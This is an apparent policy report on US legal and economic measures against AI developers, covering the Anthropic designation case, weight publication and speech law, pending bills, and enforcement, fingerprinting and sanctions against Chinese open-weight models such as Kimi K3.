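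Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deliberate, deceptive subversion. That seems the better reading of a law that lists "manipulate" alongside sabotage, although the majority had a point that a model that refuses an order mid-operation can get soldiers killed whatever its developer intended. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and being treated as a national security threat.

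The FASCSA designation remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of late November, the court had apparently not decided. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the dispute has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

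Whichever court is right, the designation did not depend on how dangerous Claude would be in the wrong hands. If Anthropic had accepted one contract term in February, it would probably have escaped designation with the same model. In any designation, if the stated danger would disappear once the company signed an agreement, the government is using the designation to bargain, and a test of the model's capabilities will not help the company get off the list.

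An open-weight developer would be in a slightly better position, since the Pentagon could run and retrain its own copy without asking. But many open-weight licences restrict how people may use the model. A developer that refused to waive a licence term forbidding autonomous weapons might face the same designation, particularly if the Pentagon also wanted future versions of the model.

### Is publishing weights speech?

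A law against publishing weights would raise a First Amendment question that neither Anthropic dispute raised. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the United States required a licence to put strong encryption software on the internet.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him. The judges reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another. They treated the government's licensing system as a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking, and faulted it for giving officials almost unlimited discretion without firm deadlines or proper court review. The ruling never became binding precedent,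 because the court withdrew it to rehear the case before more judges and the government then relaxed its rules.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a course website. The government allowed him to export a printed textbook chapter containing such code, but required a licence to export the same code in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also held that the government may regulate what code does if the rule serves a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts no more speech than necessary. The ruling still binds federal trial courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.

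Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code is. Programmers write and read source code, but a training program produces weights, and nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers. Weights are more like object code, and the *Bernstein* panel deliberately left open whether the First Amendment protects object code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order forbidding a website to post a program that unlocked DVDs. The judges accepted that the program was speech, but found that the order targeted what the program did when someone ran it. A government could defend a ban on dangerous weights on similar grounds.

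The developer could reply that weights are a scientific result, which researchers publish so that others can check and build on it. Some researchers examine the weights to find the patterns that produce a model's behaviour. A paper describing how to train the model would have much stronger protection, and a government that banned the weights but allowed the paper would have better grounds to say it was regulating the weights' function.

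Courts would probably give weights some protection and then ask whether the rule was narrow enough. Much would then depend on the procedure. The Supreme Court held in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, that a licensing body must decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and allow prompt review by a court. A rule with a published capability test, a deadline of a week or two and written reasons could meet those requirements, but an unexplained letter that allowed 90 minutes to comply and set no date for a decision would almost certainly fail them.

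These protections matter for foreign models too. Moonshot has no First Amendment rights in China, but Americans have a right to receive information from abroad, which the Supreme Court recognised in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) when it struck down restrictions on foreign political mail. An American wanting to download K3 could rely on that case, though the argument about function would also apply.

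### The White House framework and the bills in Congress

The administration's current policy on new models is voluntary. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, developers may show the government an advanced model up to 30 days before release. The August framework for closed models grew out of that order, and the White House does not plan to publish it, Axios reports. The framework does not restrict open models once a developer has released them.

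The framework has no penalty of its own, but Kessler warned at the July hearing that BIS can restrict the spread of a model whose developer skips the voluntary route, according to S&P Global. That is a serious threat to a closed developer, as the Fable episode showed. In *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, Kahn (2026) calls the result a licensing regime that the government denies having. American open-weight developers face the same threat, but almost entirely before publication. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that the framework could help Chinese open-source companies.

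Three proposals in Congress would replace voluntary review with law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a developer might not know what would get its model blocked. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. None of the three was law by early December.

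Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading labs. The government could block risky training, and a lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

| Plan | Trigger | Power to block | Likely effect on open weights | Penalty or pressure |
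|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework | A developer volunteers a closed model | None | Leaves released models alone | None in the framework, but BIS may send a licence letter |
| FRONTIER Act | The government finds a model dangerous | Yes | Useful only if the finding comes before the upload | The block itself |
| MONITOR Act | A developer wants to release an advanced model | Yes, by refusing approval | Could stop an American upload | No lawful release without approval |
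| SAFE AI Act | The government finds a model dangerous, or capabilities grow too fast | Yes | Evaluators could see the model before publication | Liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |
| Amodei's plan | Risk assessments and outside tests at frontier labs | Yes, including during training | Could stop a dangerous model before there are finished weights to publish | Anthropic's earlier proposal in June tied penalties to global revenue |

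Requiring approval before release suits open-weight models best, because a refusal can't work after the weights are published. How liability would apply is less certain. If a third party removes a model's safeguards and the model then breaks into a hospital's computers, a court would have to decide whether the model's action was "unintended" and whether the original developer should pay for the damage. A developer that could not rule out liability might stop publishing weights, even for models that would pass any reasonable test.

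All three bills would also be easier to enforce against American developers than Chinese ones. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that there is "a huge overlap between the best open-source models and the best Chinese models." A US regulator could refuse to approve Kimi K3 for release in the United States, but Moonshot could still publish the weights on a server in China, and Americans might download them from there.

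## Enforcing a designation after the weights are public

Kimi K3 was available on Microsoft's cloud platform two weeks after it was announced. By then, a government that objected to the model had to deal with American hosts, their customers and an unknown number of private copies, as well as with Moonshot, the developer.

### Kimi K3's first two weeks

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and at first offered it through its own service. Its Hugging Face page publicly counted down to the release of the weights on 27 July. Fireworks AI (2026), an American host, dates the creation of its K3 entry to 19 July. The entry may have been only a placeholder, but it suggests that large hosts prepare well before the public can download the weights.

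The weights came out on time as a 1.56-terabyte download. Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that seven providers were already offering K3, mostly at Moonshot's own price, through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts. On 29 July the American host Together AI (2026) announced a partnership with Moonshot. By 30 July Microsoft's cloud customers could use the model through Fireworks, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026).

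Officials who wanted to act before release therefore had 11 days. UK AISI and CAISI published their preliminary cyber test on the seventh day, which left four days to reach a decision, draft an order and hear Moonshot's reply. UK AISI planned to wait until the weights were public before testing K3 on the same basis as earlier open models.

Fuller tests have taken longer. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, 22 days later. But it cites Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so it probably came out at least 31 days after the model, nearly three times as long as K3's release window.

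Formal orders are slower still. The DeepSeek order appeared 88 days after the date on it, eight times the length of the window, and about 21 months after DeepSeek released R1. The government published the Acronis order 69 days after it took effect, according to the dates in Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). Neither order was meant to stop a release, so officials could presumably move faster if they had to. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic came three days after Fable 5's release, though such a letter would not work on Moonshot.

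The developer also decides how much time officials have to act before release, and can leave them none. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking as an open-weight model on 6 November 2025, and CAISI evaluated it later that month, when anyone could already have downloaded a copy. To act before release, officials would need the evidence and a draft order ready in advance. In most cases, they should probably plan to enforce a designation after release.

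### Where a government can still act

Cutting off a developer's access to chips and overseas computing slows its next model and limits how many customers it can serve itself. According to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*, Moonshot had so little spare computing power that it paused new sign-ups after the K3 launch. Such a shortage may push customers to other hosts, many of them American. The House Select Committee on the CCP considers China's dependence on foreign chips and cloud computing a major weakness, but says gaps in US policy and enforcement have kept Washington from fully exploiting it.

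The US government has little direct control over whether a Chinese developer publishes a model, and much less than the Chinese government has. Uren wrote in July that the Chinese government was reportedly considering export controls on new open-weight models.

Hugging Face is an American company and could take down a file within hours of a valid order. But a 1.56-terabyte download takes about three and a half hours on a one-gigabit connection, so any organised group that wanted K3 could have had it by the second day. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out that copies of open models also spread to other repositories and file-sharing networks. A late takedown mostly affects people who have not yet downloaded the model.

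Cloud hosts are the most useful place to act because most people who want to use K3 have to rent the hardware. Hosts could sell access to earlier Kimi models without dealing with Moonshot, but K3's licence requires a contract, which makes them easier to restrict. Interconnected argues that this contract is plainly a transaction that sanctions or the ICTS rules can forbid. Together AI's partnership covers all of Moonshot's future open-weight models, so blocking Moonshot would disrupt those releases too. Moonshot could reduce this risk by dropping the licence term, but it would lose the income.

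Hosting often involves several companies. Microsoft's *FW-Kimi-K3* page describes the service as a "Non-Microsoft Product" and warns that customers' data will leave Microsoft's systems, because Fireworks runs the model. An order against "hosting" K3 should state whether it binds the company that runs the model, the company that sells access or both, because otherwise each may assume that the other has to act.

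Companies that build products on the model are harder to deal with because there are so many of them. Tom's Hardware reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase uses GLM-5.2 and Kimi in production. If such a company relies on a host, an order to the host is enough. If it runs its own copy, officials first have to find out about the copy, which may be on machines with no internet connection. They would usually learn of it through a contract audit, a lawsuit or an employee's report.

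Payment restrictions work well against the developer's own service. An individual can get around a blocked website fairly easily, but Tom's Hardware describes limits on payments and app availability as effective. These limits don't affect someone who runs the weights for free.

The table rates each point for a US measure against Moonshot, assuming that the courts accept the legal authority for it.

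| Where the government acts | Legal reach | Speed | Share of K3's present use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and cloud supply | Strong over American chips, weaker over overseas data centres | Slow, since it mainly affects the next model | Only Moonshot's own service |
| Decision to publish | Weak over a Chinese developer | Had to happen within 11 days | All of it, if it had worked |
| Model hubs | Strong over Hugging Face, weak over copies elsewhere | Hours | Small after the first few days |
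| Cloud hosts | Strong over American hosts, weak over foreign ones | Days to weeks | Probably most American business use |
| Application companies | Strong over federal contractors, moderate over others | Months | Moderate |
| Payments and investors | Strong where American banks or investors are involved | Days | Moonshot's own service and paid agreements |
| Private copies | Weak in practice, whatever the law says | Slow, and often never | Probably few users, but including the most determined attackers |

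The last column is a rough estimate because there seems to be no public figure for how K3's use divides between hosts and private machines. Download counts, such as the 41% share of Hugging Face downloads that Stan (2026) reports for Chinese models in *Hugging Face CEO*, are a poor substitute. A host can download a model once and serve thousands of customers, while an automated system may download the same file every day.

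### Renamed, compressed and merged copies

An order against K3 also has to address models people have made from it. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples. Compression, usually called quantisation, stores each weight less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them. Each method produces a new file, which its maker can rename.

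A modified copy of a model may carry no sign of where it came from. Together AI tells customers that they can fine-tune Kimi models and remove the attribution to Moonshot, but Databricks, another American host, forbids removing it in its terms. On Hugging Face, naming a model's parent is optional and nobody checks the answer. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a count in which more than 60% of models on the site named no parent.

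Fingerprinting can fill some of this gap. Two models trained separately have almost unrelated weights even if they share a design, while an altered copy usually keeps most of its parent's weights. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool samples a small part of a model's weights and compares it with a database of 37 base models. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, a compressed copy of the French model Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool picked the correct parent for all 13 derived models in the main test and made no false matches in 107 difficult comparisons with unrelated models, though that result is still compatible with a true false-match rate of about 3%.

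Merged models are harder to trace. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) tested a method based on how models refuse requests. It traced 76 derived models to the correct family out of six, with the narrowest margins for merged models. An enforcement agency would have a harder task, because many of the models it checked would not belong to any family in its database. Heavy retraining can also make models harder to trace. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that methods that compare weights directly gave clearly lower scores for some fine-tuned models, though another method in the same study gave scores close to 1 for all the fine-tuned models.

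These methods need the weights, which an agency could demand from a host. When the agency can only send questions to a product, it needs a test such as the one in *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026). The test uses multiple-choice questions that the original model consistently gets wrong in an unusual way, since a derived model tends to make the same mistakes. In one example, a fine-tuned relative gave the same answer as the original on 39 of 40 such questions, while an unrelated model did so on 10. Across 770 pairs of models, the test identified 87.8% of the related pairs and wrongly matched 1% of the unrelated ones.

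A 1% error rate is a bigger problem than it sounds if an agency screens many products. Suppose it tests 10,000, of which 100 contain K3:

- K3 products found: 87.8% × 100 ≈ 88
- Other products wrongly flagged: 1% × 9,900 = 99

More than half of the flagged products would be unrelated to K3. The agency could reasonably use this test to decide which products to examine, but it should compare the weights before penalising anyone.

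Even a certain match does not show who made the copy or whether a company used it after the order took effect. Comparing weights also can't detect distillation, so it would not help an agency decide whether a model trained on DeepSeek's answers was "developed using" DeepSeek. A failure to match is weaker evidence than a match. Zhang and colleagues assumed that nobody had altered the suspect model to avoid their test, and Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that such attempts have defeated fingerprints previously thought robust.

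A 2025 dispute shows what can go wrong when no neutral party does the analysis. An anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between parts of Huawei's Pangu Pro model and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied copying, and the group's analysis then went offline. People argued for days about whether 0.927 was high, until someone compared it with the scores for unrelated models, which were roughly 0.3 to 0.7. An agency that relies on a fingerprint should publish the scores for unrelated models and give the accused company what it needs to repeat the test.

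### Earlier sanctions on shared code

Governments have faced a similar problem with open-source software, where the code is public but the people who write it depend on American platforms. In 2019 GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, restricted some services for users in sanctioned places, including Iran, but left public code available. It lifted the limits for Iran in 2021 after getting a US licence. *The Impact of Sanctions on GitHub Developers and Activities* (Fan, Hovhannisyan and colleagues, 2024) studied about 156,000 user profiles and found that many targeted developers managed to keep working. Developers also returned to GitHub after the limits ended, so the restrictions seem to have done less lasting damage than one might fear.

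In 2022 GitHub suspended some Russian developers' accounts. According to *In War and Peace* (2022), it did not warn the affected projects' maintainers, and all of the suspended users' contributions to discussions disappeared, including proposed changes and bug reports. Until GitHub restored the material, projects with no connection to the sanctions were missing part of their records, which can include warnings about security flaws.

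The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. In October 2024, Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of its senior developers, removed about a dozen people with Russian links from the list of maintainers, who review changes to parts of the code. At first he cited only "compliance requirements". Several days later, another maintainer explained that the lawyers' advice concerned people whose employers were under US sanctions. The removals left the code itself in place, so they did little to keep Linux from sanctioned companies, and the kernel lost reviewers who knew that code.

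Platforms and suppliers can easily go further than the law requires, because a mistaken removal usually costs them less than a sanctions penalty. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the database company MongoDB stopped selling to all customers in Russia and Belarus, including those who only wanted its cloud service. Unclear rules make this worse. National Law Review notes that the Acronis order left contractors unsure what counted as prohibited "use". A hub similarly unsure about K3 might delete an American university's altered copy, or close the account of a former Moonshot employee who now works elsewhere.

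The Treasury could prevent much of this with a general licence that expressly permits security reports, research on published weights and the hosting of discussion pages. A hub should also notify the owner before it removes a file, except in an emergency, and should keep a record of the page and offer an appeal. These steps would not weaken a measure meant to stop large hosts from selling access.

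### Measuring whether enforcement works

Agencies already collect some of the necessary information. CAISI looked at adoption as well as security when it evaluated DeepSeek. According to Bot Mutiny, the DeepSeek order encourages agencies to monitor their network traffic and log unusual activity until they remove the products. This monitoring would reveal requests to DeepSeek's servers but not a copy running on an agency's own machine, so agencies also need an inventory of the models inside the software they buy.

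For a measure against private hosting, an agency could collect figures like these:

| Measure | Sign that enforcement is working | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that hosts process with the model | Falls at American hosts by the deadline | Moves to foreign hosts used by the same customers |
| Fingerprint checks on a random sample of hosted models | Few confirmed copies | More copies under new names |
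| Audits of federal suppliers | Suppliers had already disclosed the models they use | Auditors find undisclosed copies |
| Time between the developer's major releases | Lengthens after a cut in its chip supply | Stays the same |
| Appeals against removed files and accounts | Few succeed, and platforms correct mistakes within days | Many succeed, or people abandon lawful research |

The Treasury could require hosts to report their token counts as a condition of any extra time to wind down. Foreign hosts would not have to report, so the Treasury would have to rely on public figures for them from services such as OpenRouter.

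A fall in use does not by itself show that an order worked. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro in October, three months after K3, and many customers would have moved to the newer model without an order. An agency should measure the combined use of a developer's models, starting several months before the order, and compare the trend with that of a similar developer it has not designated. If use of Moonshot's models at American hosts fell by 60% and use of Z.ai's fell by 10% over the same period, the order probably had a large effect, though some of the difference could be customers moving from Moonshot to Z.ai.

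## Effects on developers' business and on competition

Even a well-enforced order can hurt a model's users more than its developer. An American company that downloaded GLM-5.2 for free loses a useful model if the government forbids its use, but Z.ai loses no revenue. The harm to a developer depends on where it gets its money, chips and staff, and on which of these the government's measure cuts off.

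### What each instrument cuts off

The table covers a developer's dealings with Americans. It assumes that an ICTS order forbids both hosting the model and using the developer's API.

| Channel | Entity List | Blocking | ICTS order | FASCSA order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API sales | Open, but customers may need a licence to send unpublished code | Closed | Closed | Closed for federal work |
| Hosting fees | Open, but engineers must limit what they send back | Closed | Closed | Closed for federal work |
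| Enterprise contracts | Open, but technical support is risky | Closed | Partly closed, depending on the order | Closed for federal work |
| Chips and cloud | Chips closed, rental usually open | Closed | Open | Open |
| Investment and share sales | Open | Closed | Open | Open |
| Staff | Open, but Americans may not share unpublished technology without a licence | Closed to Americans | Open | Open |

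The Entity List mainly affects what a developer buys, ICTS and FASCSA orders affect what it sells, and blocking affects both. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) describes two lists outside the table that affect business in other ways. The Treasury's list of Chinese military-industrial companies limits American investment in the listed companies' shares, and the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies restricts their business with defence contractors.

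Blocking would also force American employees to leave, because Americans may not provide services to a blocked company. Most staff at a company like Moonshot are presumably Chinese, so this would matter more to a developer with a laboratory in California.

Losing one channel can reduce the income from another. A developer that cannot get enough chips may have to turn customers away, as Moonshot did when it stopped accepting new subscriptions after launching K3. If the weights are public, those customers can use another company that hosts the model, and the developer may earn a fee instead of the full price.

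### Z.ai after its listing

Z.ai is a useful case because it has been on the Entity List for almost two years and publishes its accounts. A Federal Register (2025) notice of 16 January 2025 named ten companies in the group, then called Zhipu. The stated ground was that they advanced China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. The notice did not identify a military customer or a specific model. It required a licence to supply the companies with any item subject to US export rules, with a presumption of denial.

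In a statement reproduced by Geopolitechs (2025), Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would "not materially affect our business". A company in its position would say this whether or not it was true, but earlier rules had already limited Zhipu's access to the most advanced American chips, according to a Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral (2025). Zhipu had also raised about $410 million the month before, which gave it money to adapt.

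Zhipu AI kept publishing GLM models, including GLM-4.5 in July 2025 and GLM-5.2 in June 2026. GLM-5.2 ranked second worldwide, behind Claude Fable 5, on one list of models for building websites, according to *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* (Feng, 2026). American companies adopted the models despite the listing. The coding tools Cursor and Windsurf integrated them, and Coinbase used GLM-5.2 in production.

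Z.ai's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 954 million yuan ($142 million), about five times that of a year earlier and more than in all of 2025. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026) reports that 825 million yuan came from its API and related services. Installing models on customers' own systems brought in 14% of its income, down from 85% a year earlier. The company still lost 2.1 billion yuan, more than twice its revenue, and spent about the same amount on research and development.

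Zhipu's shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, less than a year after the company was added to the US Entity List. In the table below, the offer price, record price and September closing price come from Yicai Global's *Z.AI Gains as Chinese AI Giant Raises Revenue Forecast* (2026), and the November price comes from 每日经济新闻's *智谱港股跌超10%* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Share price (HK$) | Recent news |
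|---|---|---|
| 8 January | 116.20 (offer price) | Flotation |
| 26 June | 2,980 (record) | GLM-5.2, and US limits on Anthropic's newest models |
| 1 September | 1,230 | First-half results |
| 17 September | 740 | Plan to raise about $5 billion from shares and bonds |
| 20 November | 323.60 | A broad fall in Hong Kong technology shares, a day after new US limits on overseas computing |

Zhipu was worth $128 billion in June, according to *Zhipu share sale* (Dina, 2026). At the November share price, it was worth about $20 billion, with its unlisted shares valued at the same price. That share price was 89% below the record but still nearly three times the offer price.

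### What the listing caused

The flotation and the revenue growth show that a listed developer can raise money and find customers, but the listing may still have slowed Z.ai's growth. The company's half-year results, as reported, do not break down revenue by country, so they do not show whether American customers stayed away.

Z.ai's share price cannot settle the question either, since trading began a year after the listing. It does offer some evidence about the effect of a different restriction, the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. On 15 June, the first trading day after the letter, Z.ai's shares rose by as much as 48%. 金融界's *智谱一度飙升48%！海外顶尖模型遭出口管制，AI国产替代逻辑再被引爆* (2026) attributed the rise to Chinese customers needing a replacement for Claude. But shares in MiniMax, another Chinese developer, rose by little more than 8% at their highest that day. Z.ai had also just opened GLM-5.2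 to all subscribers of its coding service, which probably explains much of the difference.

*Z.ai's HK$1tn rally tests China AI boom* (Li, 2026) raises the further possibility that few shares were available to trade, so modest demand could move the price a long way. The US limits on Anthropic probably helped Z.ai, but by much less than 48%.

The listing's most likely effect was on Z.ai's computing. Yicai Global reports that Z.ai runs its models for customers on a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made chips. *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre* (Chang, 2026) describes reports that the company had completed a one-gigawatt computing centre that uses only Chinese chips. The listing gave the company a strong reason to switch to Chinese chips, but earlier chip rules gave unlisted Chinese developers a similar reason.

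The delay to GLM-5.5 is even harder to attribute to the listing, because its reported causes affect unlisted Chinese developers too.

A future blocking order could disrupt Z.ai's bond repayments, which the Entity List has not done. The company's November return to the stock exchange, *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (Z.AI Co., Ltd., 2026), shows 20.14 billion yuan of convertible bonds due in 2027, or about $3 billion. Holders can exchange them for shares at HK$892.50 each, but they have no reason to while the shares trade near HK$320, so Z.ai may have to repay the money. The bonds settle in dollars, and dollar payments usually pass through American banks, which would have to stop the payments if the Treasury blocked the company.

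### Studies of other listed companies

Albertson and his colleagues at MITRE, a research organisation that mostly serves the US government, compared 149 Chinese companies on the Entity List with similar unlisted ones, using financial accounts from 2012 to 2024. Their method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change at the unlisted companies from the change at the listed ones. If a listed company's revenue grew 10% while revenue at similar unlisted companies grew 40%, they would attribute the 30-point gap to the listing. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, and they did follow similar paths before the listings.

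On average, listing reduced revenue by 58%, total assets by 36% and employment by 33%. The revenue reduction grew from 35% in the first year to 82% after five years, though the five-year figure comes only from companies listed before 2020. Albertson and colleagues found no significant effect on profit or on the solvency ratio, a measure of whether a company can meet its debts.

These estimates could understate or overstate the harm. The researchers needed at least three years of accounts after each listing, so companies that closed sooner are missing, and the true harm may be greater. But a listed company may have moved business into a new company that does not appear in the data, which would make the harm look greater than it was. Only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese entries had enough data to include.

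Applying the 58% figure to an AI developer would be a mistake. The data end before Z.ai's listing, and many companies in the study made electronics or other equipment. A manufacturer that loses an American component may have to redesign its product. But Z.ai had already lost legal access to the best American chips, and the export rules don't cover much of the software it needs because that software is published.

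Studies of how listing affects innovation have conflicting results. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, found that listing reduces the number and quality of a company's patents, though the effect is smaller for strong innovators. Several other studies that Albertson and his colleagues cite found that patents and research spending rose after a listing. Both findings could be true at different times, since a company may lose useful partners at first and then spend heavily on replacing American technology.

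American suppliers also lose business. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, examined 156 US companies whose Chinese customers were added to the Entity List or two related lists between 2010 and 2022. The suppliers' shares fell about 2.5% more than overall market movements would have predicted. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and the group lost $130 billion in total.

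The suppliers were also 50% to 75% more likely than comparable exporters to end relationships with Chinese companies that were not on the lists, perhaps because they feared that goods would reach a listed company indirectly. Over the next three years, they did not make up for these losses with customers in the United States or allied countries. An American company that sells servers or software to several Chinese AI developers might similarly leave the whole market after one of them is listed.

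The Chinese companies found new Chinese suppliers and bought more from foreign ones. Crosignani and colleagues give the example of ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, whose sales to listed companies grew until the Dutch government restricted those sales several years later.

### Would the threat of a listing stop a release?

A developer deciding whether to publish dangerous weights would compare the likely cost of a listing with the value of publishing. All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a developer earns $500 million a year, 30% of that revenue is within US reach, and publishing brings a 40% chance of a listing that cuts it off:

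$500 million × 30% × 40% = $60 million expected loss a year

The threat works only if publishing the weights is worth less than $60 million a year to the developer. Open release can be very valuable, since it may bring hosting fees, outside improvements and attention from investors. Krywko (2026) points out in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot did not have enough computing power to meet demand for K3, and publishing the weights let other companies run the model on their own hardware.

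Suppose publishing the weights is worth $80 million to the developer. It would still come out $20 million ahead after subtracting the expected loss from a listing, and it would keep the weights private only if the chance of a listing exceeded 53%. If only 5% of its revenue were within US reach, even a certain listing would cost it $25 million, less than it gains by publishing, so the threat would not deter it.

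With a test, the developer may also be able to remove the dangerous capability and pass. Suppose this work costs $5 million a year, the less capable model is worth $75 million, and the developer still has a 2% chance of being listed.

| Choice | Net gain with 30% of revenue in US reach | Net gain with 5% in US reach |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the model as it is | $20 million | $70 million |
| Keep the weights private | $0 | $0 |
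| Remove the capability, pass the test and publish | $67 million | $69.5 million |

A developer with substantial American revenue has a strong reason to make its model safer, while one without such revenue still does slightly better by publishing the dangerous version. The risk-threshold test greatly strengthens the threat of a listing against a developer with that revenue, because the developer can avoid a listing and still release the model openly.

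The calculation probably overstates the threat because it counts lost revenue rather than lost profit. Z.ai's API business had a gross margin of 25% in the first half of 2026, so losing $60 million of those sales would reduce its gross profit by about $15 million. At that margin, the developer with 30% of its revenue within US reach would still gain slightly more by passing the test (about $69 million) than by publishing the dangerous version ($65 million).

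A listing that also cut off access to chips would hurt a developer more, and could hurt even one with no American customers. Most Chinese developers would lose little extra, because they already cannot legally buy the best chips.

The threat also depends on how much publishing changes the risk of being listed, since officials might list the developer for military ties anyway. If the chance were 30% without publication and 40% with it, the expected loss from publishing would be only $15 million in revenue. The United States has not yet listed any AI developer for releasing dangerous weights, so a developer has little reason to think publication adds even 10 percentage points.

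### How much American companies depend on Chinese models

There seems to be no reliable count of US companies that use Chinese models. The best public figures come from OpenRouter. In August 2026, seven of the ten models that processed the most text there were open-weight models from China, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek also overtook Google in weekly requests that month, after Google had led for 51 weeks.

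These figures probably overstate American business use. OpenRouter has customers in many countries, and large companies are more likely to buy directly from Anthropic or a cloud provider. In a survey of developers that Mozilla published in the same report, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. The survey was not limited to Chinese models.

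Open models' price advantage over closed models has shrunk. In early September the best open model cost 60% as much as the best closed one. DeepSeek had raised its prices for generated text in August to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their earlier level, and Z.ai's average API price more than doubled in the first half of the year. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for the model. This is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

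Suppose an American company pays $4,000 a month to send K3.1 Pro a billion tokens and get 200 million back. If a ban forced it to switch to Opus 5.5, it would pay $8,000, but if GPT-6.1 Sol did the job equally well, its bill would not change. The cost of a ban depends on whether a company uses the Chinese model only for its price or because it needs to run or modify its own copy.

A company that needs the weights has to choose another open model, and the American ones are further behind closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a common index. The table shows how far behind the open models were on 3 December 2026.

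| Model | Score | Days behind the best closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model | 368 | 0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | 337 | 93 |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | 323 | 177 |

A ban on Chinese models would thus set these users back by 84 days of progress. K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, but the gap grows until the next open release.

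The result also depends on the measure. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind at its release in July 2024. On the four benchmarks in SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up*, open models caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo only with that release, when GPT-3.5 Turbo was more than a year old. The labs may also have better unreleased models. An estimate of the harm from a ban should therefore use the tasks that the affected companies do.

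### Who gains from each kind of rule

A ban on Chinese models, a risk threshold for all models, and a threshold that exempts less capable models would help different companies.

| Group | Ban on Chinese models | Threshold for all models | Threshold with less capable models exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed American labs | Gain customers and lose price competition | Pay for testing, but gain if open rivals fail | Much the same, with more small rivals left |
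| American open-weight developers | Gain customers who need the weights | Small ones may stop publishing | Small ones can continue, while the most capable face tests |
| Chinese developers | Lose American sales even if their models are safe | Keep the market if they pass | The same, and less capable models avoid tests |
| American hosts | Lose popular products | Lose only models that fail | The same, with fewer models to check |
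| American users | Pay more or use weaker models | Lose only dangerous models | The same, with more choice |

Amazon would be one of the clearest winners from a ban. A bank that runs K3.1 Pro on its own machines to protect customer data might well replace it with Amazon's Ergo, because Claude and GPT cannot be downloaded. A company that uses K3.1 Pro through an API could switch to a closed lab more easily. Amazon's cloud business would also lose some hosting income.

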